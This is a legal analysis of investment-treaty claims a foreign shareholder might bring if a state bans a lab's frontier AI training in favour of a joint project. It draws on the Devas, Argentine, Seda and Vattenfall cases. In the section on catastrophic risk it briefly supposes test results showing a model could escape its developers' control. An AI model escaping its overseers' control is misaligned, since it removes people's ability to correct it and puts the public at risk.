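However, S owns only 5% of L, and most of L's other shareholders may be citizens of H who lost just as much. H's best authority on national treatment is probably *GAMI*, in which an American minority shareholder complained that Mexico had expropriated its sugar company's mills but not those of other Mexican owners. The tribunal said that a domestic company does not gain international protection from discrimination merely because a foreigner buys some of its shares. It also accepted Mexico's aim of putting the industry in the hands of solvent companies as a plausible reason for the distinction.

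S might have a better chance under the most-favoured-nation clause if R's main backers came from other member states of the project. S could then argue that H had favoured investors from those countries over investors from T.

Whatever the merits of its choice, H might also have a defence under the American agreements, like NAFTA, which exclude government procurement and subsidies from national treatment. In *Mesa Power v. Canada* (2016), a Texan wind developer complained that Ontario had privately negotiated a favourable deal with a consortium led by Samsung while other companies waited in a queue. The tribunal treated Ontario's electricity purchases as procurement and dismissed the discrimination claims. Forethought's design, in which the project hires a company to build the AI, might fit that exclusion. But S would direct its complaint at the ban on L, which is not a purchase. The exclusion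 also does not cover FET, although Mesa lost its FET claim too, by a majority decision.

#### Criteria that H could defend

H's clearest reason for choosing R would be better security, especially if independent testers had tried to steal model weights from both labs. H could also rely on each lab's record of reporting accidents and its willingness to accept inspectors. If the project needed only one developer, technical ability or cost could also justify the choice.

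H's defence would be weak if it had chosen R as a national champion. McLaughlin (2022), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law*, points out that AI is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, which gives the first company a large advantage and governments a reason to protect their own companies. Excluding L because it had foreign shareholders would be discrimination on its face. H would then need a security exception, or proof that those shareholders posed a danger.

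A state's stated reason for a decision must also be the real one. In *Odyssey Marine Exploration Inc. v. United Mexican States*, Mexico refused an American company an environmental permit to dredge phosphate from the seabed. A majority of the tribunal concluded in 2024 that the minister had not refused the permit on genuine environmental grounds. The company won about $37m, even though NAFTA's standard of fair treatment is narrow.

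#### The hearing and the reasons

*Lemire v. Ukraine* is the nearest precedent for a regulator allocating a scarce right among competitors. Joseph Lemire, an American, owned a music station that applied for more than 200 radio frequencies over several years and won one, while rivals built national networks. The regulator gave no reasons for its choices, and there were signs of political interference, the tribunal found. In 2010 the tribunal held that Ukraine had breached the FET standard, and it later awarded $8.7m. Lemire had no right to any particular frequency, just as L has no right to a place in the project, but he was entitled to a fair process.

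Failing to give reasons can also breach the minimum standard. Guatemala's electricity regulator had to consult an expert panel before it set a distributor's tariffs, and then largely disregarded the panel's conclusions without explaining why. In *TECO v. Guatemala* (2013), the tribunal found this arbitrary and awarded the American investor $21m.

H should therefore publish its criteria before it chooses, and let every lab apply. If it doubts L's security, it should tell L why and give it time to answer or fix the problem. H should then give L a written decision that applies the published criteria, and someone with no stake in R should be able to review it. If the decision relies on classified intelligence, H could give L a summary and let a reviewer with clearance see the rest.

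A joint project makes this harder, because H may not control the decision. If the members chose R by a secret two-thirds vote and recorded no reasons, H would have none to give a tribunal. H would be wise to insist on written reasons before it agrees to enforce the result.

### Handing over weights as the price of entry

Suppose instead that the project had offered L a place on condition that it surrendered its model weights and source code. Some treaties prohibit performance requirements, which are conditions that a state imposes on how an investor runs its business. These prohibitions often cover forced transfers of technology. NAFTA barred a state from making an investment hand over its technology, production methods or other "proprietary knowledge" to anyone "in its territory". The CPTPP and the American agreements with Singapore, South Korea and Oman contain similar bans. Most BITs have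 no such clause, as Lightfoot and colleagues note, so S might have to rely on FET instead.

Weights and source code are fairly clearly proprietary knowledge, but it is less clear whether H has imposed a requirement. If H's law said that L must hand over its weights or close, the ban would apply. If L could carry on as before and had to share its weights only to receive public money, H would have a good defence, because the American agreements have a separate, shorter list of conditions that a state may not attach to an advantage, and technology transfer is not on it. The project falls between these two cases, because H would call membership an advantage, but L cannot train frontier models without it and so has little choice.

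The phrase "in its territory" could also work against S. If L had to send its weights to a project facility in another member state, H could argue that nobody in H had received them. Several of these treaties also allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided the measures are not arbitrary. To rely on this exception, H would have to show that pooling the weights made people safer and that inspecting them at L's own premises would not have been enough.

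Lightfoot and colleagues suggest that a state might breach such a clause by requiring access to an AI company's models as a condition of regulatory approval, even for cybersecurity or transparency. That seems too broad if officials only test a model without moving its weights. A tribunal would be more likely to object if R's engineers could study the weights.

There is little case law on forced transfers. The *S.D. Myers* majority refused to extend NAFTA's list of prohibited requirements beyond its wording. A pending case against Canada may add to the case law. Its claimants invested in Geophysical Service, which surveyed the seabed and licensed the data to oil companies. They argue in their written case, excerpted in OGEL's *Theodore D. Einarsson and others v Canada ICSID Case No. UNCT/20/6* (2022), that Alberta court decisions confiscated the company's copyright and forced it to transfer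 proprietary knowledge to third parties. They are claiming $534.4m. The tribunal heard the case in March 2025, and the Government of Canada's *Theodore David Einarsson, Harold Paul Einarsson and Russell John Einarsson* lists it as active. If the claimants win, a lab could argue that its model weights deserve at least as much protection as seabed survey data.

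## Rulings on national security as a defence

H could answer any of S's claims by arguing that it excluded L to protect national security. International law gives H three ways to make that argument. They differ in who judges the danger, how much H must prove and whether H still has to pay.

An essential security exception is a clause in the treaty itself. Where it applies, the treaty's promises do not restrict the measure, so H has not breached the treaty and owes no compensation under it. A tribunal normally decides whether the state has met the clause's conditions, but some clauses leave most of that judgement to the state.

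The plea of necessity comes from customary international law, so H can raise it even if the treaty has no exception. Most tribunals take the test from Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. The ban must have been "the only way" to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". It must not seriously harm an essential interest of another state, and H must not have contributed to the situation. H has to prove each element, and the tribunal decides whether it has done so. Even a successful plea leaves open whether H should compensate S for its loss.

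H can also ask the tribunal to defer to the government's judgement on security when applying the ordinary tests for expropriation and fair treatment, including the police powers doctrine. H has less to prove this way than if it raised a separate defence, but S can still win.

### Deference in Global Telecom v. Canada

Global Telecom, an Egyptian company, helped finance a new Canadian mobile phone operator in 2008. Canadian law limited foreign control of such operators, so most of Global Telecom's shares carried no votes. When Canada relaxed the law, Global Telecom tried to convert them into voting shares, but a national security review prevented the conversion. Global Telecom brought a claim under the treaty between Canada and Egypt, arguing that the review was arbitrary, baseless and opaque.

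The tribunal dismissed the case in 2020. *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, a note by the law firm White & Case on how such disputes might affect AI companies, reports that the tribunal deferred significantly to Canada's decision.

The case would help H if H could not fully explain the ban without revealing secret intelligence. But the tribunal did examine Canada's review under the ordinary standard of fair treatment. Canada was also not running a rival phone company, and S would argue that H deserves less deference than Canada did because H has a stake in the project that benefits from L's exclusion.

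### Argentina's economic crisis

The best-known rulings on necessity concern Argentina's economic collapse in 2001 and 2002. The government froze bank deposits, defaulted on its debt and ended the peso's link to the dollar. It also ended the dollar-based gas tariffs that CMS, the pipeline shareholder, had relied on.

Several American investors sued under the same treaty. Its security clause permits measures "necessary" to maintain public order or protect a state's essential security interests. *Huawei Strikes Back* (Du, 2022) reports that the tribunals all accepted that a severe economic crisis could qualify, but disagreed about whether the crisis in these cases was severe enough.

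The *CMS* tribunal ruled in 2005 that Argentina's economic crisis did not excuse it from its treaty obligations, because the country had not reached total economic and social collapse. It also found that Argentina had other ways to respond and had contributed to the crisis through its own policies. In 2006 the *LG&E* tribunal disagreed in a case about the same tariffs. It excused Argentina for about seventeen months, from December 2001 to April 2003, and awarded nothing for losses in that period. The *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals agreed with *CMS* in 2007, but Francisco Orrego Vicuña presided over all three tribunals, so their awards are not fully independent of one another.

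Part of the disagreement was about what "necessary" means. The *CMS* tribunal read the customary plea into the treaty clause and so required Argentina to show that it had no other option. A committee that reviewed the award in 2007 called this a serious legal error. The treaty clause determines whether there is a breach, while the customary plea excuses a breach that has occurred. The committee had no power to correct the error, so the damages stood.

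*Continental Casualty* (2008) avoided this mistake. The claimant was an American insurer whose Argentine subsidiary had lost heavily when the government converted its dollar assets into pesos. The tribunal asked whether the measures had made a real contribution to ending the crisis, and whether a less harmful alternative was reasonably available. Argentina passed this test on nearly every point, so the insurer won $2.8m of the more than $100m it had claimed.

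If S's treaty contains the word "necessary", H should therefore argue for the *Continental Casualty* test. Du notes that recent tribunals have mostly treated the treaty clause and the customary plea separately. But even a successful defence may expire, as *LG&E* shows. If H justified its ban by a particular emergency, S could claim for losses it suffered after that emergency ended.

### India's cancelled satellite deal

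India has defended the same decision before two tribunals under two treaties. The decision concerned a 2005 agreement by Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, to lease 70 MHz of radio spectrum on two satellites to Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders. Devas planned to offer broadband and video services across India.

In February 2011 the Cabinet Committee on Security annulled the deal. It announced that India needed the spectrum for defence and paramilitary forces, but also for railways, other public utilities and "societal needs". An Indian official later explained that the societal needs included distance learning, telemedicine and crop forecasting.

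#### CC/Devas

Devas's Mauritian shareholders sued India under the India-Mauritius investment treaty, which exempts any state action "directed to the protection of its essential security interests". The Permanent Court of Arbitration's 2016 *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits* explains how the tribunal interpreted this exception.

India argued that the tribunal should not second-guess a cabinet committee on security. The tribunal held that the clause was not self-judging, because nothing in it gave the state full discretion. As IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018) explains, India had to show that the decision related to essential security interests, but not that cancelling the contract was its only option. The tribunal added that an investor who challenges a security decision bears "a heavy burden of proof", such as showing bad faith.

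Most of the dispute was therefore about India's mixed purposes. The majority accepted that reserving spectrum for the armed forces was directed to essential security, but not that reserving it for train tracking was. It estimated that security could reasonably require no more than 60% of Devas's spectrum. It held that the exception covered that share and that India had expropriated the other 40%. The tribunal also found unanimously that India had breached its duty of fair and equitable treatment, according to the case summary *CC/Devas (Mauritius) Ltd. v. India*.

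The 60% figure was the majority's estimate of how much of the spectrum the military might reasonably receive, though White & Case describes it as the share of the decision that security concerns motivated. India had not allocated any spectrum to the military when the tribunal heard the case, and the award contains no calculation of the figure.

#### Deutsche Telekom

The German company Deutsche Telekom had invested in Devas through a subsidiary in Singapore and sued under the treaty between Germany and India. That treaty permits restrictions only "to the extent necessary" to protect essential security interests. In December 2017 the tribunal unanimously rejected the whole defence. It also found that India had breached fair and equitable treatment, as IISD's *India found in breach of BIT with Germany by UNCITRAL tribunal* reports.

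The tribunal asked whether the annulment was principally targeted at protecting essential security and objectively required to do so, taking into account reasonable alternatives. It said it would give India some deference, and it did not require the annulment to be the only possible measure or limit the exception to emergencies. But India had the burden of proof, and the evidence in the record was unfavourable to it.

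At a meeting in December 2009, the armed forces asked for more spectrum and then agreed to look for other ways to meet the need. Nothing in the minutes suggested that the Devas contract was an obstacle. Other papers showed that officials feared a scandal because Devas seemed to have paid too little, and thought the contract's penalties for late satellites were too harsh. The senior officials involved did not testify. India's witnesses said one of them, the retired head of the space agency, was too busy and too senior to travel.

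India's conduct after the annulment damaged its defence even more. Its ministries argued for almost four years about who should have the spectrum. The telecommunications department also kept 40 MHz in the same band and put it up for commercial auction in 2016. The tribunal reasoned that there would have been no such delay if the military need had been urgent.

#### Why the results differed

The wording of the treaties explains much of the difference. A measure can be directed to security without being necessary for it, and the *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal said that its treaty required a closer connection. The tribunals also treated mixed purposes differently. The *CC/Devas* majority divided the spectrum into a security part and a public-interest part, while the *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal looked at the decision as a whole and found that a measure with so many possible uses was not principally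 aimed at any of them.

The treaties' wording only partly explains the different outcomes, though. David Haigh, who dissented in *CC/Devas*, would have rejected the defence even under the looser clause, because India had not decided what the spectrum was for. The second tribunal agreed with his reasoning, and it had also seen less heavily redacted versions of some documents than the first had.

H's ban has the same weakness if its papers mention jobs, exports or national leadership in AI alongside safety. Under a clause like the Mauritian one, a tribunal might separate the ban on training from the decision to favour R. If it attributed 60% of S's loss to security, S could claim at most 40% of $3.5bn, or $1.4bn. But a training ban would be harder to divide than 70 MHz of spectrum, and a tribunal could refuse to try. Under a clause like the German one, H could lose the whole defence.

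### Clauses that let the state decide

A self-judging clause lets the state decide what its security requires. The American agreements with South Korea and Singapore both have one, which provides that nothing in the agreement shall "preclude a Party from applying measures that it considers necessary" for "the protection of its own essential security interests". The Indian and Argentine treaties lack the words "it considers". The exception in the American agreements also covers measures that a state considers necessary for its obligations on international peace and security, and allows the state to withhold information if it determines that disclosure would harm its security.

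A footnote in the Korean agreement says that if a state invokes the exception in an investment arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". The Singaporean agreement does not have this footnote.

#### What a tribunal might still review

Without the footnote, a tribunal could probably still check whether the state invoked the exception in good faith, because the law of treaties requires states to perform all their treaty obligations in good faith. Du notes that some lawyers reject even this check, because the clauses do not mention good faith and the test is vague.

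The clearest guidance comes from trade disputes. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine complained that Russia had blocked Ukrainian exports from crossing Russian territory. A World Trade Organization panel let Russia define its own security interests, but required a minimally plausible connection between those interests and the measures. Russia met this test, while Saudi Arabia partly failed it in 2020 because its refusal to prosecute a company that pirated Qatari sports broadcasts had no plausible connection to security.

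The trade rules also list the situations in which a state may use the exception, such as war or another emergency in international relations. The American investment clauses have no such list, so a tribunal would have less to test. If the United States banned large training runs and published a reasonable account of the dangers, it would easily pass a plausibility test.

#### Seda v. Colombia

No investment tribunal had decided a case on a self-judging clause when Du was writing in 2022, but one did in *Seda v. Colombia* (2024). Angel Seda, an American developer, was building a hotel and housing complex near Medellín when Colombian prosecutors moved to seize the land, which they linked to drug traffickers. He and other investors sued under the American agreement with Colombia, which has the same exception as the Korean one, including the footnote.

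Colombia invoked the exception and won. The clause was self-judging, so Colombia could decide for itself what threatened its national security. The United States supported Colombia's reading of the clause, although the claimants were American. In *Deutsche Telekom*, by contrast, the tribunal approved of a European human rights ruling that a man's alleged drug dealing did not count as a threat to national security.

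#### Claims against the United States

SK Telecom, GIC, Temasek and the Oman Investment Authority can arbitrate against the United States, but all four would face a self-judging clause. SK Telecom is in the weakest position because of the Korean footnote. The other three could at least argue bad faith, since the Omani agreement has the same basic wording as the Singaporean one.

The exception applies only if the United States invokes it. The United States might hesitate to tell South Korea, a likely member of the joint project, that Korean companies' investments had no protection. South Korea can also invoke the exception against American investors, including Coupang's shareholders. But if a claim were worth several billion dollars, the American government would have a strong reason to invoke it.

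An Argentine or Ukrainian shareholder would have a better chance, because the American treaties with those countries date from the 1990s and use only the word "necessary". The United States has long maintained that this older wording is self-judging too, but the tribunals in the Argentine cases rejected that reading.

### Treaties with no security exception

Many older European treaties have no essential security clause. Britain's BITs from the 1970s to the 1990s typically leave it out, as does the 1982 treaty between China and Sweden that Huawei relies on in its pending claim. A host state without the clause can still ask for deference or plead necessity under customary international law. Du expected Huawei to face "an uphill battle" despite the missing clause.

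European states' newer investment agreements treat national security differently from their older ones, so a state's defence may depend on the investor's nationality. Britain, for example, could invoke a self-judging security exception against a Japanese investor under the CPTPP, but might have no exception against an investor from the United Arab Emirates with shares in the same lab.

| Treaty | Security clause | What a tribunal can review |
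|---|---|---|
| India–Mauritius | Action "directed to" protecting essential security | Whether security was the purpose, with wide deference |
| Germany–India, US–Argentina | Measures "necessary" to protect it | Purpose and reasonable alternatives, with some deference |
| US–Singapore, US–Oman, CPTPP | Measures the state "considers necessary" | At most good faith and plausibility |
| US–Korea, US–Colombia | The same, with the footnote | Very little once the state invokes the clause |
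| Many older European BITs | None | The whole measure, subject to customary necessity |

### A joint project justified by catastrophic risk

H would first have to show that catastrophic AI risk is a security matter. The *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal required an interest that goes to the core of state security, rather than an ordinary public interest. An AI system that helped terrorists make a biological weapon, or that its developers could no longer control, would threaten H's population directly. If H proved that L's training runs carried such a risk, it should meet this condition more easily than Argentina did with its economic crisis.

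The argument would be new, however. White & Case's examples of AI risks that might lead states to act on security grounds are access to sensitive data, biased output and military use. A danger from a domestic lab's own research does not resemble the usual security case, in which a government distrusts a foreign owner.

#### Whether the danger must be imminent

Treaty exceptions do not usually require an imminent danger. Both Indian tribunals accepted that future military needs could be essential security interests, although India faced no imminent attack. H could therefore act even if it expected a catastrophe to be years away.

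The defence of necessity under customary international law is stricter. The leading case is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1997. Hungary had abandoned a dam project on the Danube that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, because it feared damage to drinking water and wildlife. The court accepted that a distant danger can be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable, but it found the dangers Hungary described too uncertain and rejected the defence.

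H could hardly prove that catastrophe was certain. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but that is evidence only of a serious possibility. H's best reply would be to cite the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 25, which allows some uncertainty about the future if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Test results showing that L's next model could escape its developers' control would therefore help H much more than a survey.

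#### Whether licensing would have been enough

S would argue that H could have licensed training runs instead of banning them. This would probably defeat the customary plea of necessity, because the commission's commentary rules out the plea if the state had another lawful option, even a more expensive or less convenient one.

A treaty clause that says "necessary" is easier for H to satisfy, because H has to consider only reasonable alternatives. H could argue that inspectors cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, or that a licence would not prevent theft of its weights. S would answer that H already trusts R to train frontier models under supervision, so H could have supervised L in the same way. H would then need evidence that the risk grows with each additional lab, or that L's security was worse than R's.

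Under a "directed to" clause, a better alternative would not by itself defeat the defence, though it might suggest that H had another motive. Under a self-judging clause, H itself would decide between a ban and a licence.

H would also have trouble meeting two further conditions of the customary plea. If H had subsidised L's data centres or bought its models for years, S would say that H had contributed to the danger. And if the project gave its members exclusive control of the most powerful AI, states outside it might argue that the ban threatened their essential interests. H would be unwise to rely on customary necessity unless its treaty gave it no other defence.

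#### Whether the state profits from the project

In Forethought's design, member states would own most of the joint project, so S would cite any expected profit as evidence that H had banned L for commercial reasons. In *Deutsche Telekom*, India's auction of nearby spectrum helped defeat its security argument.

Making money from the ban does not prove bad faith. A tribunal would care more about whether the ban made sense without the revenue. If H let R train only the models that its safety plan required, the income could look incidental. Security would look like an excuse if H set the training limit just below the size of L's next model and then let R sell a larger one to L's customers.

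The treaty's wording would determine how much this mattered. Under a "necessary" clause, H would have to show that security was the main purpose, and a few cabinet papers about market share could seriously weaken its case. Under a good-faith test, a tribunal would probably accept a commercial benefit as long as the security reason was plausible. If S's treaty had the Korean footnote, it might not matter how much H earned.

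### Whether states have a duty to regulate AI risk

H could also argue that it had no real choice, because international law already obliges states to control catastrophic AI risk. Druzin and colleagues make this argument most fully. They begin with the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is not a good reason to delay action against serious and irreversible harm.

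They maintain that this has become a general principle of international law and applies to any threat to human existence. They also cite the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to take steps to protect people, including from private companies, as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that if AI might cause human extinction, states must regulate its development even though nobody knows how likely extinction is.

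The International Court of Justice has since given states a partial model in the form of its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. The court held that states have binding duties to protect the climate under both treaties and customary law. A state can breach those duties by failing to regulate private companies, or by granting licences and subsidies to fossil fuel producers. The court also treated precaution as part of the care that states must take.

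*The Thin Line Between State Regulation and Investor Protection* (Turmanauli, 2026) explains that governments can use the opinion to defend climate measures against investors. If a newer treaty exempts regulation unless its effects are manifestly excessive, a measure that carries out a legal duty should look less excessive than an optional policy. Investors may also find it harder to argue that they reasonably expected the rules to stay the same. Older treaties lack this exception, but a tribunal can still interpret their promises in light of a state's other legal obligations.

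Turmanauli writes only about climate, so H would have to extend the argument to AI. H could argue that a permit for L's training run, like a licence for an oil field, was a past decision that international law later required it to reverse. H might also cite the opinion only as background, to show that it acted reasonably, much as the tribunal in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* used the tobacco convention.

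The comparison has serious weaknesses. The court could rely on several climate treaties and on decades of scientific assessments that governments had approved. There is no comparable treaty on catastrophic AI risk, and Druzin and colleagues concede that scientists disagree on whether AI poses an existential threat. They also acknowledge that the precise legal content of the precautionary principle is disputed. They propose how courts should develop the law, so H could not present their conclusion as a settled rule.

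Even if the duty existed, it would not necessarily excuse H from paying S. A general duty to control AI risk leaves a state free to choose among licensing, inspections, limits on chips and a ban. H could comply with both that duty and its investment treaty by banning the training runs and compensating foreign shareholders. The two obligations would conflict only if having to pay compensation made it impossible for H to act.

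Turmanauli asks whether investment law can require compensation for something climate law obliges a state to do, but does not claim that the court answered this question. She also warns that a measure may still breach a treaty if it singles out particular investors or favours domestic competitors. A duty to make AI safer would help H justify the training limit, but would do little to explain why H chose R over L.

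S could even use the duty against the project. If extinction risk obliges states to stop dangerous training, S could ask why H was paying R to carry out such training. H would then have to prove that R could do the same work safely.

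## Settlements and threats: Vattenfall and the German nuclear phase-out

S and H might never reach an award. A government that doubts its defences can pay an investor to drop a case, and an investor can use even a doubtful case to bargain. The best-known settlement of this kind followed Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima disaster. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned energy company, sued Germany under an investment treaty and accepted €1.425bn in 2021. But Germany also paid three German companies that had no treaty to invoke under the same agreement, so it would be wrong to attribute all of Vattenfall's payment to its treaty claim.

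### From extension to phase-out

In 2001 the German government and the energy companies agreed to phase out nuclear power. A 2002 law gave each reactor a fixed amount of electricity it could still generate, after which it had to close. The law set no closing dates, and companies could transfer unused amounts from older reactors to newer ones.

The government that took office after the 2009 election wanted to keep the reactors running longer. In late 2010 parliament gave the reactors extra electricity allowances, which Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann calculate would have extended their lives by 8 to 14 years.

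The extension lasted only a few months. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted down. Within days, Germany ordered its oldest reactors offline. A law that took effect in August cancelled the extra allowances and set a closing date for every reactor, with the last to close at the end of 2022.

Vattenfall owned half of a reactor at Krümmel, two-thirds of one at Brunsbüttel and a fifth of one at Brokdorf. The first two never restarted. Technical faults had kept them out of service for most of the time since 2007, but their unused allowances were still valuable because other reactors could have used them to generate electricity.

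### Vattenfall's treaty claim

Vattenfall filed its claim with ICSID in May 2012 under the Energy Charter Treaty, which investors also used against Spain and which Germany has since left. According to ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021), Vattenfall alleged unlawful expropriation, unfair and discriminatory treatment, broken commitments and a failure to protect its investment.

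Vattenfall wanted compensation for its losses and did not challenge the phase-out itself, the German broadcaster DW reported. The tribunal also saw the dispute as being about whether owners should be paid when a democratic decision closes their plants before the end of their economic life. S could frame its own claim this way, accepting that H may end private frontier training and arguing only about who should bear the cost.

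Press reports first put the claim at €3.7bn. The government later put it at about €4.7bn plus interest, according to the Bundestag's *Vattenfall-Klage gegen die Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2015), a set of answers to questions from members of the German parliament. By March 2019 Vattenfall was asking for €4.38bn, or €6.10bn with interest, according to a later set of answers the Bundestag published under the same title. Vattenfall then reduced the claim several times as it sold allowances from Krümmel and salvaged parts.

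After the *Achmea* judgment, Germany argued that EU law prevented a Swedish company from taking an EU member state to arbitration, but the tribunal rejected this in August 2018. Germany also tried twice to have arbitrators removed for bias, without success. The tribunal heard the parties on damages in November 2020, more than eight years after Vattenfall had filed, but had still not decided whether Germany had broken the treaty.

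The German environment ministry (BMU 2021) reported that the government had spent €25.5m on its defence by April 2021, including €10.7m on lawyers and €8.8m on forensic accountants. If H had to argue about the value of an AI lab, which has no published price per unit of output, the accountants might well cost more than the lawyers.

### The Constitutional Court's rulings

While the arbitration continued, the energy companies challenged the 2011 law in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In 2014 the economy minister reportedly thought the German companies' complaints had little chance and that the result of the arbitration was completely open. In December 2016 the court upheld most of the law but found that some owners deserved compensation.

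The Federal Constitutional Court first had to decide whether Vattenfall's German subsidiary could bring a complaint, since a foreign state ultimately owned it. The court allowed the complaint as an exception because the company would otherwise have had no remedy against the law. *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (Federal Constitutional Court, 2016) summarises the court's reasoning on the merits.

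The court held that Germany had not expropriated anything. Under the German constitution, an expropriation requires the state or someone else to acquire the property, and nobody had acquired the reactors or the allowances.

It also held that Germany could cancel the extra allowances of 2010 without compensation, although they equalled an average of 12 years' production per reactor. The companies had given nothing in return for the allowances and had had too little time to adapt their businesses to the longer reactor lifetimes. Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors, but the court reasoned that, with a high-risk technology, parliament may give weight to an event that only changes how the public sees the risk.

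The law was nevertheless unconstitutional in two respects. RWE and Vattenfall could not use up their original 2002 allowances in their own reactors before the new closing dates, while their competitors could. Those allowances deserved more protection than the later ones because the companies had received them as compensation for the original phase-out. The law also made no provision for money that companies had invested in their reactors between late 2010 and 16 March 2011, when they were entitled to rely on the extension.

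Parliament had until June 2018 to correct this. The court required appropriate compensation, but not necessarily the full value of what the companies had lost. Parliament passed a compensation law in July 2018, but the court rejected that too. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the law was to take effect only once the European Commission had approved it or issued a binding statement that no approval was necessary. The Commission's officials had sent only a non-binding letter, so the law had never come into force.

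The court added that the law would have been insufficient anyway. It required companies to try to sell their unused allowances to competitors on adequate terms before claiming compensation, but they could not know in advance which terms would count as adequate. A company that received a poor offer had to accept it or risk getting no compensation from the state.

### The 2021 agreement

In September 2020 the government told parliament that it was not negotiating a settlement of the arbitration. The court published its second decision on 12 November, and the tribunal's hearing on damages began nine days later. On 5 March 2021 the government announced an agreement with all four companies.

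The Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021) contains the full contract, which the parties signed on 25 March. It provided for these payments by the German state:

| Company | For unusable electricity allowances | For wasted investments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425m | None | €1,425m |
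| RWE | €860m | €20m | €880m |
| EnBW | None | €80m | €80m |
| E.ON | None | €42.5m | €42.5m |
| All four | €2,286m | €142.5m | €2,428m |

Vattenfall and RWE received €33.22 for each megawatt-hour they could no longer generate. The ministry based this rate on its estimate of the profit a typical nuclear operator would have made, using current electricity prices and the costs of a real reactor. E.ON bought the right to use some of Vattenfall's allowances for €13.92 per megawatt-hour, and the state paid the difference. E.ON's payment added €181m to what Vattenfall received.

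In return, the companies had to end all their litigation over the phase-out. Vattenfall could not collect its compensation until it had taken the agreed steps to end the ICSID case. The companies also promised not to bring new treaty claims over the agreement or the law that implemented it, and any that did would have to repay their compensation with interest.

Vattenfall asked to end the arbitration on 1 November 2021, and the tribunal closed the case eight days later without ruling on whether the phase-out had broken the treaty. The arbitration had lasted nine years. Each side paid its own costs and half of the tribunal's.

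H could copy these waivers, but if it settled only with L, S could still bring its own claim, because tribunals usually treat a shareholder's treaty rights as separate from the company's. In the German case, Vattenfall's Swedish parent, a claimant in the arbitration, signed the contract. H would have to include S in the deal too, or make L promise to reimburse H for anything S later won.

### How much of the payment was for the treaty claim

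It is doubtful that the €1.425bn Germany agreed to pay Vattenfall was a treaty settlement, because Germany also paid about €1bn to RWE, EnBW and E.ON, which are German companies and could not have sued their own government under the treaty. UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)* lists the €1.425bn beside a claim of €4.7bn, which makes it look like a treaty settlement worth about 30% of the claim.

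RWE is the most useful comparison because it had the same problem as Vattenfall and received the same price per megawatt-hour. If the treaty claim had given Vattenfall an advantage, it would probably have received a better price. Vattenfall received more money than RWE mainly because it had more unusable electricity.

The government maintained that the arbitration did not influence the amount. Vattenfall's chief executive similarly called the deal "a conservative implementation of the court decisions in Germany", according to the Cyprus Mail's *Germany to pay €2.6bn to close nuclear plants* (2021). Both had reasons to say this, since the government did not want to appear to have given in to a foreign company and Vattenfall had just agreed to a fraction of what it had demanded.

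The treaty claim may also have raised the compensation for all the companies. The Constitutional Court had criticised Germany for treating them unequally, so if the government had offered Vattenfall a higher price to end the arbitration, it would probably have had to pay RWE more as well. Each additional euro per megawatt-hour would have cost about €74m across the two companies. With a claim of up to €6.1bn pending, the government might have thought this worthwhile.

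*Vattenfall vs. Germany* (Boué 2021) argues that Germany paid far too much. Boué, an arbitration lawyer, thinks Vattenfall could not have expected much more than €1.4bn even if it had won, because investors usually inflate their claims. The environment minister defended the price, which she said was well below the companies' original demands (Clean Energy Wire, *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators*). Those demands are a poor standard for judging the result, since the companies chose them.

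Germany had to pay something because of the Constitutional Court's rulings. The treaty claim may have affected how much it paid and how quickly, but nobody outside the negotiations can say by how much. S could cite the agreement to show that a government may compensate the owners of an industry it closes for safety reasons, but not to show that a tribunal would have ordered the compensation.

### Closing reactors and ending frontier training

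A sudden ban on private frontier training would resemble the phase-out in some ways. In both cases a state ends an expensive and potentially dangerous activity that it had encouraged, perhaps after an accident abroad. If another country's lab had a serious accident, H could cite the German court in its defence, because that court let parliament respond to Fukushima even though parliament had learned nothing new about Germany's own companies.

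Unlike the German owners, however, L has no legal right to a certain amount of the activity being restricted, which in its case is training. The 2002 law had given every reactor a definite amount of electricity to generate, as part of a bargain with the industry, and almost all the compensation was for amounts that two companies could no longer use. L would be in a similar position only if H had first capped computing power, given each lab an allowance and then cancelled the allowances.

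Without such allowances, L would have to rely on the part of the ruling about wasted investments, which was worth much less. The companies received only €142.5m for these, about half of what they had requested under the 2018 law and 6% of the total compensation. *Die Schlussrechnung (2021)*, a comment in a German economics journal, also stresses that the government's change of mind accounted for only a small part of the bill. If H had urged labs to build data centres and banned large training runs a few months later, L might recover what it had spent on data centres in between. It would probably not recover the future profits that make up most of S's loss.

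The German allowances were fairly easy to value, because electricity has a market price and a reactor's costs are known. Nobody can be as confident about how much L's next model would have earned, or whether a competitor would have released a better one first.

Germany also gave many reactors time before they had to close. The government briefly postponed the final closures during an energy crisis, so the last three reactors ran until April 2023, twelve years after Fukushima. Vattenfall's two reactors had no such transition, but the company could still sell some of their allowances. H could reduce L's losses in a similar way by letting it finish training runs already under way or sell its reserved computing power to the project.

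The most helpful difference for S is that Germany did not enter the nuclear business itself. All the private reactors had to close, and no state reactor took over their customers. H, by contrast, is moving frontier training into a project that includes R. The German court found no expropriation because nobody had acquired anything. S could argue that R and the project have acquired L's market, although *Oscar Chinn* suggests that L had no right to keep it. S could also cite the court's ruling on equality, which required Germany, even in a lawful phase-out, to compensate companies it had put at a disadvantage to their competitors without sufficient reason.

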